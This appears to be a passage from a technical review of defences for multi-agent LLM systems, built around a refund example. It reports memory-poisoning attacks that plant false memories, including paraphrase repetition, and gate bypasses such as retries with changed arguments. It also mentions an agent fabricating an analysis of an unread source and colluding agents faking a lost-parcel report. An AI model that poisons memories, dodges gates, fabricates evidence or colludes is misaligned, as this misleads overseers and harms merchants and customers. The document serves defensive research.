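Suppose the customer writes in an email that Alice approved the refund. The statement has the form of a permission, but it came from an email, so it counts as a description. B can use it to answer "What did the customer write?" but not "May I refund order 81?" Under the part of the rule about *t*, if Bruno says he prefers replacements, B can't use that preference to make a choice for Alice.

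A user can raise a claim's authority by explicitly asking the assistant to remember it, but only to the kind the user names in the request. For example, a request to remember a preference from a document can't turn the document's text into a permission.

SAFE-Mem assumes that users have authority over their own affairs. It doesn't check whether the merchant gave Alice the right to approve refunds, so B still needs to trace her authority back to the merchant.

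When retrieved claims contradict each other, SAFE-Mem compares their authority. If one position alone has the highest authority, SAFE-Mem keeps it and marks the others as contested. If the claims with the highest authority contradict each other, it marks the whole group as contested, and the agent reports the disagreement. SAFE-Mem would keep Alice's mistaken memory of a delivery date and mark the correct date in a courier's email as contested, because Alice has more authority than the courier. It compares only the claims that the search returned, four in the main tests, so it would miss a contradiction further down the list.

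SAFE-Mem also checks the arguments of tool calls. It blocks a call if an identifier in the arguments is missing from the request and appears only in memories below the required level. For example, the call fails if the account number for the refund appears only in the customer's email. However, the check covers only identifiers that appear in the memories supplied to the model, so an account number the model invented would pass.

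### What SAFE-Mem prevented and what it cost

The main test used MPBench, a benchmark in which documents, emails and web pages contain material meant to plant false memories. The table gives results for GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-4o-mini. A-MemGuard compares memories with each other to find suspicious ones, and TMA-NM withholds everything that came from outside content.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Requests to remember something that worked |
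|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% / 49.8% | 75.9% / 79.5% |
| A-MemGuard | 13.1% / 41.0% | 70.3% / 73.5% |
| TMA-NM | 2.7% / 2.4% | 9.6% / 9.6% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% / 6.2% | 86.3% / 85.9% |

TMA-NM stopped about as many attacks as SAFE-Mem, but it made memory nearly useless, because most requests to remember something came with outside content. SAFE-Mem could keep the user's sentence and restrict the rest. It also doesn't give a claim more authority because several web pages repeat it. When attackers planted five paraphrased copies of a claim, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 68.1% of the time against A-MemGuard and 7.5% against SAFE-Mem.

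SAFE-Mem stored the false claims in 38.0% of attacks with GPT-5.6-terra and 57.6% with GPT-4o-mini, but they reached the model's context for the later question in only 1.1% and 2.8%.

When Li and colleagues showed the model inadmissible memories with a marker limiting them to description, successful attacks rose from 2.6% to 6.2% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% with GPT-4o-mini. *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) tested stored claims that contradicted evidence in the prompt. The claims misled the model in 92% of cases when the prompt included memories word for word, in at least 82% under every other wording that kept them, and never when the prompt left memories out. Together with Kwon's results on warnings, this is fairly strong evidence for withholding a memory that the agent is not allowed to use, instead of including it with a caution.

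However, withholding inputs can also keep a model from using information it needs. Liu and Ding's two filters reduced failures across four kinds of task by 6.7 and 8.8 percentage points, but they also raised the rate at which the model ignored a preference it should have used, by 7.6 and 5.3 points. With SAFE-Mem, GPT-5.6-terra correctly answered 61.3% of questions about long conversations, up from 50.2% with an ordinary memory. The improvement came from SAFE-Mem's better store, which also keeps passages in the speakers' own words. The same store without the admission rule scored 64.9%, so the rule lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

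SAFE-Mem worked less well when a document merely suggested something about the user. With GPT-5.6-terra, the agent still stated the suggestion as fact in about half of those cases.

Another test used a memory of patient records shared by several users, one of whom was the attacker. The agent wrote code for the wrong patient in response to 72.4% of the victim's questions, but the check on tool calls stopped all of that code from running. Without the rule about whom a claim's authority covers, 44.4% of the attacks ran. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped every attack, but it removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem.

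The admission rule is fixed, but a model determines what kind of claim each request needs. If it wrongly classes a request as needing only a description, outside text becomes admissible. GPT-5.6-terra matched human labels 94.0% of the time on whether a request needed more than a description, and GPT-4o-mini matched them 85.3% of the time. In attacks that tried to obtain credentials, GPT-4o-mini classed 44% of the later questions as needing only a description, while GPT-5.6-terra classed none that way. For refunds, a builder can avoid this weakness by fixing each tool's required kind of claim in code, so that the refund tool always requires a permission, however the model classes the request.

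### Fixed rules, graded trust and human approval

Fixed rules suit permission decisions because they give the same result for the same labels, and an auditor can see which condition failed. However, someone has to anticipate the cases, and a wrong label produces a wrong decision with no sign of uncertainty. Liu and Ding have a model describe each memory, including whom it concerns and whether it is a fact or a preference, while fixed code decides what the memory may do. A persuasive email might still influence the description, but it can't add a new use to the code.

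Graded trust suits questions of degree, such as which report B should read first when it has two about the same parcel. It keeps weak evidence available when nothing better exists. The main difficulty is choosing the numbers. MAP-Graph cuts a memory's integrity by 55% for a private ancestor and 75% for an untrusted one, and showing that these penalties are about right would require data from real decisions.

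Some decisions have no good rule or score. Suppose A proposes the shared note "Refund damaged parcels without asking for photographs". Past refunds might show that this saves time, but *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* argues that an update's usefulness does not by itself authorize wider use. The note would change how every agent treats customers, so it should require approval from somebody responsible for refund policy.

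In *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026) make the general case for such approval. They recommend it where the aim is good judgement, honesty about evidence or keeping agents' roles distinct, but prefer automatic tests where a property is easy to measure. They reserve full review for memories that all agents will share. An agent's private notes, archived documents and notes on current tasks get lighter checks, so the reviewer doesn't have to approve everything.

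In the design by Cuadros and colleagues, a shared entry records who drafted it, what evidence supported it, who approved it and which version it replaced. Reviewers also keep rejected versions so later readers can see why an idea failed. The evidence for the design comes from one running system with 12 recorded events and eight principles, all eight approved by a single operator. Before the review process existed, three plausible but false entries stayed in an automatic memory file until an audit. With the process in place, an agent still invented an analysis of a source it hadn't read, and in response the operator approved a new principle that agents should abstain when they lack evidence. Cuadros and colleagues acknowledge that these cases illustrate the process but don't show that it works better than the alternatives.

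Human approval is slow and concentrates risk in one decision, and the approver may be biased or may not understand the subject. *PerMIT* (2026) presents a memory system with formally proven safety guarantees, but these depend on the assumption that any value approved at its confirmation gate can be trusted. A person, a language model or both may operate that gate, and the proofs do not cover how carefully they review each value.

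A merchant could reasonably use all three methods. Fixed rules would determine whether B may read an entry and whether a grant covers a refund. Trust scores would rank the evidence that B may read, and a person would approve any note that becomes policy.

### Requiring more evidence for more harmful actions

Evidence takes time and money to collect. If an action has a probability *p* of being wrong and would then cost *L*, a check that catches the mistake is worth its cost *c* when

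*pL* > *c*.

If there is a 2% chance that a $120 refund is wrong, the expected loss is $2.40, so a 50-cent check is worth running. If a wrong answer to a customer costs $5 to correct, the same 2% chance gives an expected loss of 10 cents, and the check isn't worth running. A single strict standard would make B slow to answer harmless questions, while a single lax one would let bad payments through. But an attacker can raise *p* at any time, so a builder should base the requirements mainly on how large the loss could be and whether anyone can reverse it.

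He and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Admission Control*, build a gate on this principle. Their example is an agent that may switch a company's database to its backup copy. The agent has permission, but it may lack evidence that the backup is up to date and that the old database has stopped accepting changes. Their system, CAC, works as follows:

1. A policy rates the proposed action's risk, including how severe, widespread and irreversible the harm could be.
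2. The policy turns that rating into a list of conditions. Each condition specifies which kinds of evidence count and how recent they must be.
3. Fixed code marks each condition as satisfied, violated or unknown.
4. CAC permits the action only if every required condition is satisfied. It denies the action if one is violated. If a condition is unknown, CAC asks for the missing evidence or refers the case to a person, and it aborts if it can't finish the evaluation.

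A permit is a certificate for that exact action. It can be used only once, and it expires as soon as any of its supporting evidence becomes too old.

For order 81, the merchant might choose requirements like these.

| What B would do with A's message | Possible harm | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Read it | B sees private data or planted text | B may read messages from this source |
| Store it for other agents | A mistake spreads and lasts | The source, scope and expiry stay attached |
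| Tell the customer that the tests passed | B has to apologize and correct itself | An authentic report from A |
| Refund $120 | The merchant loses money | A valid grant, a current payment record and room in the running total |
| Let A refund any order up to $200 | The merchant loses money repeatedly | Approval from somebody entitled to set refund policy |

Reading comes first in the table, but He and Yu point out that it isn't always low-risk, since it may disclose something private. Reading a medical file might have stricter requirements than issuing a small refund.

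Separate conditions also prevent other evidence from making up for a missing approval, as it can with a single trust score. He and Yu prove that if unrelated evidence can raise a total score without limit, no threshold can guarantee that an input missing an approval will be rejected.

Several confirmations also give less protection when they depend on the same source. Suppose B pays when any two of three agents confirm that a parcel was lost, but A and C both get their information from the same courier feed. One error in the feed is enough to cause a wrong payment. Adding a fourth agent with its own source doesn't help if confirmations from A and C are still enough to approve the payment. He and Yu therefore let a policy set the minimum number of separate faults needed to produce a false approval.

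The table compares CAC with simpler controllers on 13 simulated database scenarios. Each controller was tested on 30 variations of each scenario, for 390 trials per controller.

| Controller | Actions attempted | Completed without harm | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks permission only | 390 | 180 | 180 |
| Also checks live conditions | 180 | 120 | 30 |
| CAC | 150 | 120 | 0 |
| CAC without requests for missing evidence | 120 | 90 | 0 |

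Most of the improvement over checking permission alone comes from checking live conditions. CAC's advantage over the live check comes from one scenario, in which three approving sources shared a fault. CAC caught it because the policy already listed that fault, so the test doesn't show that CAC could discover a hidden one. The simulation involved no language model, and He and Yu do not claim that it predicts failure rates in practice.

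Asking for missing evidence let CAC complete 30 safe actions that it would otherwise have refused. In another 30 trials the evidence was unavailable, and CAC refused actions that would have been safe. CAC also can't supply a condition that the policy's author forgot. If the merchant never required B to check whether somebody had already refunded order 81, CAC could issue a valid certificate for a second refund.

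## Withdrawing state that should no longer be trusted

An input that rightly passes every check today may no longer be trustworthy next week. By then B may have summarised it, shared it and paid out money because of it. A builder therefore needs a way to withdraw an input along with whatever depends on it.

### Four changes after admission

| Change | Example from order 81 | Record that reveals it |
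|---|---|---|
| A grant expires | Alice's one-hour permission ends at 11:00 | The expiry time in the grant, compared with B's clock |
| Somebody revokes a grant | Alice withdraws the permission at 10:05 | A revocation list or registry |
| A source turns out to be false or poisoned | An attacker wrote the courier's report of a lost parcel | A finding against the source, and provenance links to whatever came from it |
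| A true fact becomes outdated | "Nobody has refunded order 81" was true until this morning | The current entry in the payment system |

B can detect only the first change from the input itself. Signatures and provenance links stay valid through all four. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), an authentic booking confirmation remains traceable after somebody cancels the booking. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) defines a stale memory by comparing its content with the current record, because the link to the original source stays correct. The ten false messages that PCM accepted had this defect.

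The changes also affect past decisions differently. If B paid the refund at 10:02, Alice's withdrawal at 10:05 doesn't make that payment unauthorised. An outdated fact was correct when agents first used it, so only later decisions need the new value. Every decision based on a poisoned source needs review, because the source was never reliable. *PACMI* (2026) gives each memory a status: active, needing verification, historical only or superseded. An auditor could still read Alice's old permission without an agent treating it as current.

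### Memory software that returns revoked records

Marking a record as revoked achieves little if searches ignore the mark. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems on nine scenarios. Each scenario paired a revoked record that permitted a harmful action with a current policy that prohibited it. In one, the revoked record was a policy that let a single reviewer approve a software deployment.

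Graphiti's default set-up returned records already marked as revoked, as did mem0 with its normal expiry filter switched off. Both ranked the revoked record above the current policy in every scenario. The table shows how often nine models then took the harmful action, over 1,620 trials for each defence.

| Defence | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Tell the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
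| Block chosen actions that conflict with current policy | 18.1% |
| Remove revoked records before the model reads anything | 0% |

The instruction helped little because the text that reached the models didn't identify the revoked policy. Without any defence, models took the harmful action in 81.0% of trials when the prompt had no rule against it and 12.9% when it had one. The two groups of trials involved different actions, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

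The filter works only on records that have been marked as revoked. When the systems had to infer the revocation from ordinary text, Zep marked it in six of nine scenarios, Graphiti in four and the other three systems in none. Zep also doesn't expose its marks to applications. Shen and colleagues built a guard that looks for contradictions among the returned records and withholds the older one. On Zep, the guard reduced harmful actions only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials, and on several systems it sometimes withheld current policies. An early version, which inferred the records' ages from their order in the search results, withheld the current policy on one system and kept the revoked one, raising the rate of harmful actions from 0% to 100%. It is safer for whoever withdraws a policy to set its status explicitly, and for the software to filter on that status at every read.

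### Tracing what came from a withdrawn source

Suppose the courier discovers that an attacker wrote its report of a lost parcel. The merchant can deal with the consequences in five steps:

1. Follow the provenance links from the report to every memory, plan and action that depends on it.
2. Stop agents from using any of these until somebody has sorted them.
3. Rebuild the ones that other sources fully support.
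4. Keep the rest, with their lineage, where auditors can read them and agents can't.
5. Review the actions that agents have already taken.

The memory system MAP-Graph helps with the first step by marking descendants of a revoked source. For order 81, the links might look like this:

- courier's report → M₁, "The parcel for order 81 did not arrive"
- parcel locker's own log → M₁
- courier's report → M₂, "The courier accepts liability for order 81"
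- M₁ → B's $120 refund to the customer
- M₂ → B's $120 claim against the courier

Everything here except the locker's log comes from the courier's report. The merchant first blocks both memories. The log shows that nobody put the parcel in the locker, so the merchant can rebuild M₁ from the log alone. M₂ has no other support, so the merchant archives it. A reviewer would probably let the refund stand if Alice's grant covered it. B can't unsend the claim, but it can tell the courier to disregard it.

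The locker's log counts as independent only if it doesn't copy the courier's feed. M₁ and M₂ can't count as evidence for each other, because both are under suspicion. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) enforces this last rule in a similar procedure, but preserves an item if any one unaffected source supports part of it. If M₁ were "the parcel did not arrive because the courier lost it", that test would keep the whole sentence, whereas rebuilding M₁ from the log would keep only the claim that the parcel did not arrive.

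The procedure also needs complete links between each memory and the content it depends on. A runtime can record everything an agent read before writing a memory, but *MemShift* (2026) reports that this record only approximates those dependencies. A missing link leaves poisoned content in use, and an unnecessary one causes the merchant to discard good work.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on 150 constructed cases and told it which memories were faulty. It produced a correct answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% for a method that let a language model plan the repair. But when they asked the same question again using the repaired memory, the error returned in 26.6% of the corrected cases, compared with 12.1% for the other method. The rate was by far the highest for outdated facts, at 78.1%. Repeating nearly all the agent's steps, instead of only the affected ones that mattered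 to the answer, cut the overall rate to 7.1% but raised the average number of model calls from 5.7 to 24.

These cases barely tested the archive step. The method examined 143 derived memories, of which 141 had other support, and quarantined none. It repairs only the agent's own records and can't reverse a payment or recall an email.

### Short expiry or online revocation checks

Suppose Alice grants agent A permission at 10:00 for one hour and withdraws it at 10:05. How long A can still use the permission depends on how agent B checks it.

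| Method | Time the grant stays usable after 10:05 |
|---|---|
| B checks only the one-hour expiry | 55 minutes |
| A needs a new five-minute grant each time, and last renewed at 10:04 | 4 minutes |
| B downloads a revocation list every 30 seconds | Up to 30 seconds |
| B asks the registry before each refund | Only the moment between the check and the payment |

If the grant expires at time *E*, Alice withdraws it at time *t*, and B accepts revocation information up to *r* old, then

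time still usable ≤ min(*E* − *t*, *r*).

Any delay in recording Alice's withdrawal adds to *r*.

With short expiry, B doesn't have to contact anyone when a request arrives, which is useful if B belongs to another company. But an hour's work then takes 12 five-minute grants, and the service that renews them must be notified of the withdrawal. With online checks, if B can't reach the registry, it must either refuse every refund until it can or risk paying on a withdrawn grant. A merchant might reasonably let agents read records under five-minute grants and require an online check before any payment.

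### Delegates and cached results that outlive their authority

Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can continue working after its parent changes the plan. If A stops work on order 81, C may still be running with a valid token. One remedy is to make C's credentials depend on regular proof that A is running. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, which use this method to limit the "zombie window" in which an orphaned delegate can act. For example, C's credentials might expire 60 seconds after A's last proof. However, the proof shows only that A is running. If Alice withdraws her approval while A continues to run, somebody still has to revoke A's grant.

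Revoking every agent below A may go too far, because C may also be refunding order 95 for Bruno. *VERA* (2026) represents delegation as a graph in which an agent can have several authorisers, so an operator can revoke one link without cutting off the others. C would then keep working for Bruno, but B must still check that C doesn't use Bruno's grant to finish order 81. Revoking all of A's descendants can also miss a message, a reservation or a prepared transaction that has already passed to somebody outside that group (*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, 2026).

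Zhou and Zhang explain that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has gone. The table applies this to the refund and the data it is based on.

| Stage | What revocation can still do | What else the merchant needs |
|---|---|---|
| B has not sent the refund request | Stop it | Nothing |
| The payment provider has the request | Stop B from sending another | Cancellation by the provider |
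| The request has timed out | Stop a retry | The provider's record of whether it paid |
| An agent has cached an order record | Stop new reads of the original | Controls on using and sharing the copy |
| An outsider has received the record | Stop further disclosures by the agent | Nothing can recall the copy |

After a timeout, the merchant should keep counting the $120 against Alice's limit until it knows the outcome. If it releases the money too early, another agent may spend it a second time. If the provider never reports the outcome, the reservation may block legitimate refunds indefinitely.

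Cached results need a label that can change. Suppose Bruno loses access to the payment record, but the store still holds last week's summary of it. If the summary's label contains a fixed list of readers that includes him, he can still read it. If the label points to the payment record instead, the store can check who may now read that record and refuse him.

### The gap between a decision and its execution

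Even an online check leaves a short gap. Alice may withdraw her grant after B confirms it, and B may still pay based on the earlier check. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) calls this the decision boundary problem. In its example, the system approves a write by an agent with an editor's role, an administrator then removes the role, and the write still goes ahead.

Checking again just before the write narrows the gap between the two but does not remove it. Fernandez proves that if an outside event can occur in that gap, no policy or extra data can guarantee a permitted result. The check and the write have to form one indivisible step. A database transaction can achieve this, as can a lock that prevents changes until the write finishes.

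The proof is short because its assumptions already allow the interruption, and the problem disappears in a system where nothing else can run during the gap. Fernandez also accepts that separate checks can be useful when a guarantee isn't necessary. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Alice withdraws a grant in any hour. The chance that she withdraws it during a 50-millisecond gap is about 1 in 72 million, but if B waits two hours for a supervisor, the chance rises to about 1 in 500. An attacker who can choose when to act may have much better odds.

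Sending a case to a supervisor doesn't remove the problem, because the grant may have changed between B's first check and the supervisor's approval. B's gate should check the grant again after the supervisor approves, in the same step as the action where possible.

For a refund, that step usually can't include the payment, because the payment provider runs a separate system. B can check the grant and reserve the $120 in one database transaction, then send the request. If Alice withdraws her approval after that, only the provider can stop the payment. The request also needs an identifier that stays the same when B retries, so that the provider can recognise a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the arguments, splitting the request or using another tool, and the new attempt may then have a different identifier. It is therefore better for the gate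 to assign the identifier than the model.

### Draft rules for stopping agents

Two Internet-Drafts from 2026 propose rules for revoking agents' authority and for proving that a stop instruction arrived. Each has a single author, and neither is a ratified standard. *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a central program that controls agents' sessions and keeps a registry of revoked permissions. The reason for a revocation determines how far it spreads. If an agent attempts something outside its scope, the program also revokes all of that agent's descendants. A planned replacement affects only the replaced agent's session. When an operator intervenes, the operator chooses how far the revocation spreads.

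Sato acknowledges that a sub-agent can keep working after the registry is updated, until its stop signal arrives. The draft limits this delay to 30 seconds for systems in one region, unless the operator declares a longer one. B could send many refunds in 30 seconds, so the draft's requirement to check the registry before every irreversible action matters more than the time limit.

*Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) addresses what an operator may claim after sending a stop instruction. Sending the instruction, receiving it, applying it and observing its effect are separate facts, and the operator needs evidence of each for every target. For example, if the merchant tells A, C and B's gate to stop all work on order 81, it needs evidence of all four facts for each of the three.

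| Target | Received | Applied | Effect observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No tool calls in the next minute |
| B's gate | Yes | Yes | Nobody has checked |
| C | No acknowledgement | Unknown | Unknown |

Under Abak's rules, the merchant can't report that the instruction reached every target. C's silence doesn't prove that the instruction failed to arrive, because the acknowledgement may have been lost or delayed. Even three acknowledgements would cover only the listed agents, and A may have delegated work to an agent that nobody recorded. The instruction also doesn't undo anything that happened before it took effect, so the merchant must separately find out whether an earlier refund went through.

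The draft leaves the response to the operator. In this case, the merchant should first send B's gate a harmless test request for order 81. If the gate refuses the request, C can't obtain the refund through that gate, even if C never received the instruction.

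## Testing whether an admission check works

A single harmless test request shows only whether the gate rejects that request at the time of the test. To measure how often the gate is wrong, a builder needs many test inputs, including some the gate should accept, and must count several kinds of result separately.

### What to count

| Measure | Counted as a share of | Example from order 81 |
|---|---|---|
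| Inadmissible inputs accepted | All inadmissible inputs | B accepts Alice's grant after she withdrew it |
| Legitimate inputs refused | All legitimate inputs | B refuses a valid grant |
| Tasks completed on clean inputs | All tasks run without an attack | The customer receives the $120 owed |
| Labels preserved | All labels, after each step and at the end | B's note still gives the one-hour limit |
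| Forbidden actions proposed | All chances to propose one | B's model calls the refund tool for order 95 |
| Forbidden actions carried out | The same chances | The payment provider pays |

Tests need to count wrong refusals and completed tasks separately, because an agent can sometimes recover from a refusal by getting the missing evidence. If it can't recover, even a small error rate can prevent it from finishing many tasks. Suppose a task needs ten valid inputs and the check wrongly refuses each one 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent finishes only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of such tasks.

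Label losses add up in the same way, but some are worse than others. Losing the word "verified" from a note causes an unnecessary second check, but losing "expires at 11:00" may lead an agent to rely on a permission that has ended. A builder should therefore keep a separate count of labels that became more permissive.

The gap between proposed and completed actions shows how much a system depends on its gate. In the three-graph study, the gate refused every request backed by an invalid proof, but two of the four models had requested the forbidden action in more than half of the cases. The merchant should count completed actions from the payment provider's records, because payments that bypass the gate don't appear in the gate's log. Any payment in the provider's records without a matching approval in the gate's log is evidence of a bypass.

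### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive and 20 are inadmissible. A check catches 95% of the inadmissible ones and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest.

| | Refused | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadmissible | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Legitimate | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 refusals are correct, or 28%. If *b* is the share of inputs that are inadmissible, *c* is the share of those that the check catches, and *f* is the share of legitimate inputs that it wrongly refuses, then

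share of refusals that are correct = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If only two in 1,000 inputs were inadmissible, about 4% of the refusals would be correct. During an attack in which half the inputs were inadmissible, 95% would be correct. The check performs identically in all three cases, so a test report should give *c* and *f* and let each merchant put in its own *b*.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether an admission check works. This check decides correctly on 950 of the 1,000 inputs, but a check that accepted everything would be correct on 980.

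At five minutes each, the 68 refusals would take a person nearly six hours to review. A reviewer who finds that almost three in four were mistakes may start approving refused inputs out of habit. Catching all 20 inadmissible inputs would raise the share of correct refusals only from 28% to 29%, while cutting wrong refusals from 5% to 1% would raise it to 66%.

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) reports a much lower figure from one operator's system, in which agents propose that a task is complete and a verifier decides whether to accept the claim. Nguyen and Tran ran a second, experimental checker in shadow mode, where the system recorded its verdicts but did not act on them. Only two of its 518 "blocked" verdicts (0.39%) were correct, so they kept the checker advisory.

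The same checker agreed with the system's rules in 1,526 of 1,548 cases, and none of its 1,526 "safe to proceed" verdicts let through a false success. These figures can't all describe the same cases, since 518 and 1,526 add up to more than 1,548, but they show that a checker can look excellent on one measure and nearly useless on another.

### How much zero errors can prove

Suppose a check refuses all 300 inadmissible inputs in a test. If its true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

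(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A check that catches all 300 inadmissible inputs in a test could still miss about 1% of such inputs. For *n* trials without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free trials. The difference matters when an attacker can try repeatedly, because at a 1% miss rate, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of getting at least one input past the check.

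All 300 inputs have to be inadmissible. If they came from ordinary traffic like the earlier example's, only about six would be inadmissible, and zero misses out of six is compatible with a miss rate as high as 39%. A test on 1,000 ordinary inputs would measure the rate of wrong refusals to within about 1.4 percentage points, but it would include only about 20 inadmissible inputs, and catching 19 of them is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 76% to 99%. It is better to test roughly equal numbers of legitimate and inadmissible inputs, then use the formula to calculate how the check would perform in real traffic.

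Repeating similar cases also makes a test look larger than it is. In 390 trials, He and Yu's controller caused no harmful actions, which would put the upper limit at about 0.8%. But the trials were 30 variations on each of 13 scenarios, and every total they reported is a multiple of 30, so the variations probably made no difference. If we count only 13 trials, the upper limit is 21%. Even that assumes the scenarios are a random sample of the situations an agent would meet, but the researchers chose them to test particular problems.

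### Building the test set

The test builder should set up the events in each case first and derive the correct answer from them, as the benchmark for Proof-Carrying Messages does. For example, the builder might give Alice the right to approve refunds in one case and withhold it in another. If the builder instead takes the answers from the verifier under test, or from a similar one, the test will count any mistake they share as correct. A gate that ignores expiry times would then be marked correct when it pays a refund on an expired grant.

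Cases should come in pairs that differ only in authority.

| Legitimate version | Inadmissible version | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alice may approve refunds | Alice packs boxes in the warehouse | Whether the authority leads back to someone entitled to give it |
| A sends the request at 10:20 | A sends it at 11:20 | Expiry |
| The grant covers order 81 | The grant covers order 95 | Scope |
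| Alice's signed grant is attached | A customer's email reports that she approved | The source of the permission |
| Alice's grant still stands | Alice withdrew it at 10:05 | Revocation |

B passes a pair only if it accepts the first version and refuses the second. A check that accepts everything gets half of the individual cases right but passes no pairs, and random guessing passes a quarter of them. Pairs also expose a filter that reacts to wording, because the request is worded the same in both versions.

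Each pair should also appear in derived forms, such as a one-line summary or a memory that combines the grant with the payment record. The builder knows what went into each derived form and so which label it should carry. Every case must specify a use, because a summary of Alice's grant may be good enough for answering the customer but not for making a payment.

Testing for outdated authority requires cases in which the authority changes before the check, between the check and the payment, and while B can't reach the revocation registry. The only lies that Proof-Carrying Messages accepted in its own benchmark were in such cases.

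The test set should also include dishonest participants who hold valid credentials. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes certificates, signed requests, rules for tool calls and tamper-evident logs for agents that work across organisations. According to its security analysis, these measures don't directly prevent prompt injection, and collusion between authorised agents can resemble legitimate cooperation. For example, A and the courier's agent might agree to report a delivered parcel as lost. If their messages look exactly like an honest report, a gate that reads only those messages can't tell the two apart. It would need another source, such as the parcel locker's log. A builder should keep these cases in the test and report them separately, because omitting them would hide a weakness an attacker could use.

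To see what each part of a check contributes, a builder can remove one part at a time and rerun the whole set of tests. The builder needs to record every measure on each run. MAP-Graph, for example, reports that without the permission filter, harmful actions fell, but every attempt to read a forbidden memory succeeded.

Removing one component at a time can also hide overlap. If the write check and the action gate both catch expired grants, removing either one changes nothing, so both may look unnecessary. Running each component alone would reveal the overlap. Using both methods on a check with four components means testing ten versions: the full check, no check, four with one component missing, and four with only one component.

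Finally, a builder who fixes faults that the test reveals needs a second set of unseen cases for the final score.

### Testing the links between inputs and actions

A check on derived state also depends on accurate links between each item and its sources. *From Agent Traces to Trust* proposes four measures for records of these links but finds no agreed definition of any of them in the work it reviews.

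- **Trace completeness** is the share of real events and links that appear in the record. The record can't reveal its own gaps, so the builder needs a test environment that logs everything independently.
- **Dependency coverage** is the share of real dependencies that the record captures. The builder changes one input, replays the run and sees whether the later step changes.
- **Temporal consistency** counts contradictions within the record, such as an agent using a memory after somebody had invalidated it. This needs no outside information.
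- **Provenance accuracy** asks whether the recorded links are the right ones.

To test a dependency, the builder could replay B's decision on order 81 without the customer's email. If B still proposes the refund, the email wasn't necessary for that decision. However, a model's answers may vary between runs, so one replay isn't enough. Replays can also miss inputs that support the decision. If either the courier's report or the locker's log would be enough for B to conclude that the parcel never arrived, removing only one of them won't change the decision, so neither will appear to matter.

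Accuracy is harder to define, because people can reasonably draw different graphs of the same run. One annotator may include an email that B read but didn't need, while another leaves it out. The survey suggests three ways to deal with this:

1. Agree on a set of acceptable graphs and accept any of them.
2. Score each link separately, giving less weight to links that the annotators dispute.
3. Use the smallest graph that explains the result when the run is replayed.

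The third option is tidy but can discard useful information. If the smallest graph contains only the courier's report, it won't show the merchant that the locker's log also supports the refund. The merchant needs this information if it later withdraws the report, so the second option is safer for this purpose.

The results should include how often the annotators agreed, whichever method a builder chooses, because a system can't meaningfully score higher than that rate. Links that software recorded during the run should be scored separately from links that a model inferred afterwards, because only the recorded links can be checked against a log.

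### What published benchmarks cover

*From Agent Traces to Trust* lists 25 benchmark entries, a few of which combine related benchmarks. None evaluates the whole chain of evidence, tool calls, memory, safety and recovery. AgentDojo, which was used for several results on CaMeL and FIDES, labels tool calls and attacks but not evidence or memory, so a defence could stop every attack in AgentDojo and still let B make a payment based on an outdated note.

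The catalogue's two memory benchmarks, LoCoMo and MemoryArena, test how well agents remember and use information from earlier sessions, but not whether a memory can be traced to its source, is still valid or caused a later action. TaintBench has the widest coverage in the catalogue, including traces, tool calls, memory and attacks, but only partial labels for evidence. It has the same developers as NeuroTaint, the influence tracker described earlier.

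The survey covers 71 works, collected by following citations from 15 starting works. It acknowledges that its tables may omit existing benchmarks, and no second person independently checked its benchmark ratings. The tables don't include PCM-Lies or MPBench, the benchmarks used to test Proof-Carrying Messages and SAFE-Mem. A merchant could use both, but would still have to write its own test cases for its approval roles, refund limits and expiry times.

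### What the records of a working system add

A constructed test can't show whether people and agents use a check in daily work. Nguyen and Tran examined this in the system that ran the shadow checker. Its main verifier can't edit the work it judges, and it accepts a claim of completion only if 11 conditions hold. For example, the evidence must be good enough, somebody must be clearly responsible for the task, and no outdated information or veto may remain. If the verifier doesn't accept the claim, it records the outcome as "blocked", "failed" or "skipped". "Skipped" covers cases in which the verifier ran but didn't release the result, because these might otherwise be treated as missing data.

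The verifier accepted the claim in 1,791 of 1,800 verification events with a known outcome, or 99.5%. This rate may differ from how often the work was complete. Either a careful verifier judging good work or one that accepted almost anything could produce it. If 2% of the claims, or 36, had been false, the verifier could have caught at most nine of them, because it accepted all but nine claims.

The records also can't show how many tasks skipped verification, because Nguyen and Tran had no matching count of all tasks. About 98% of the rows came from one reporting cluster, and only 17 events counted as production work. Even if someone confirmed that all 17 decisions were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 16%. The study had no comparison group without the verifier. Nobody had yet needed to roll back a real task, so the recovery procedure remained untested.

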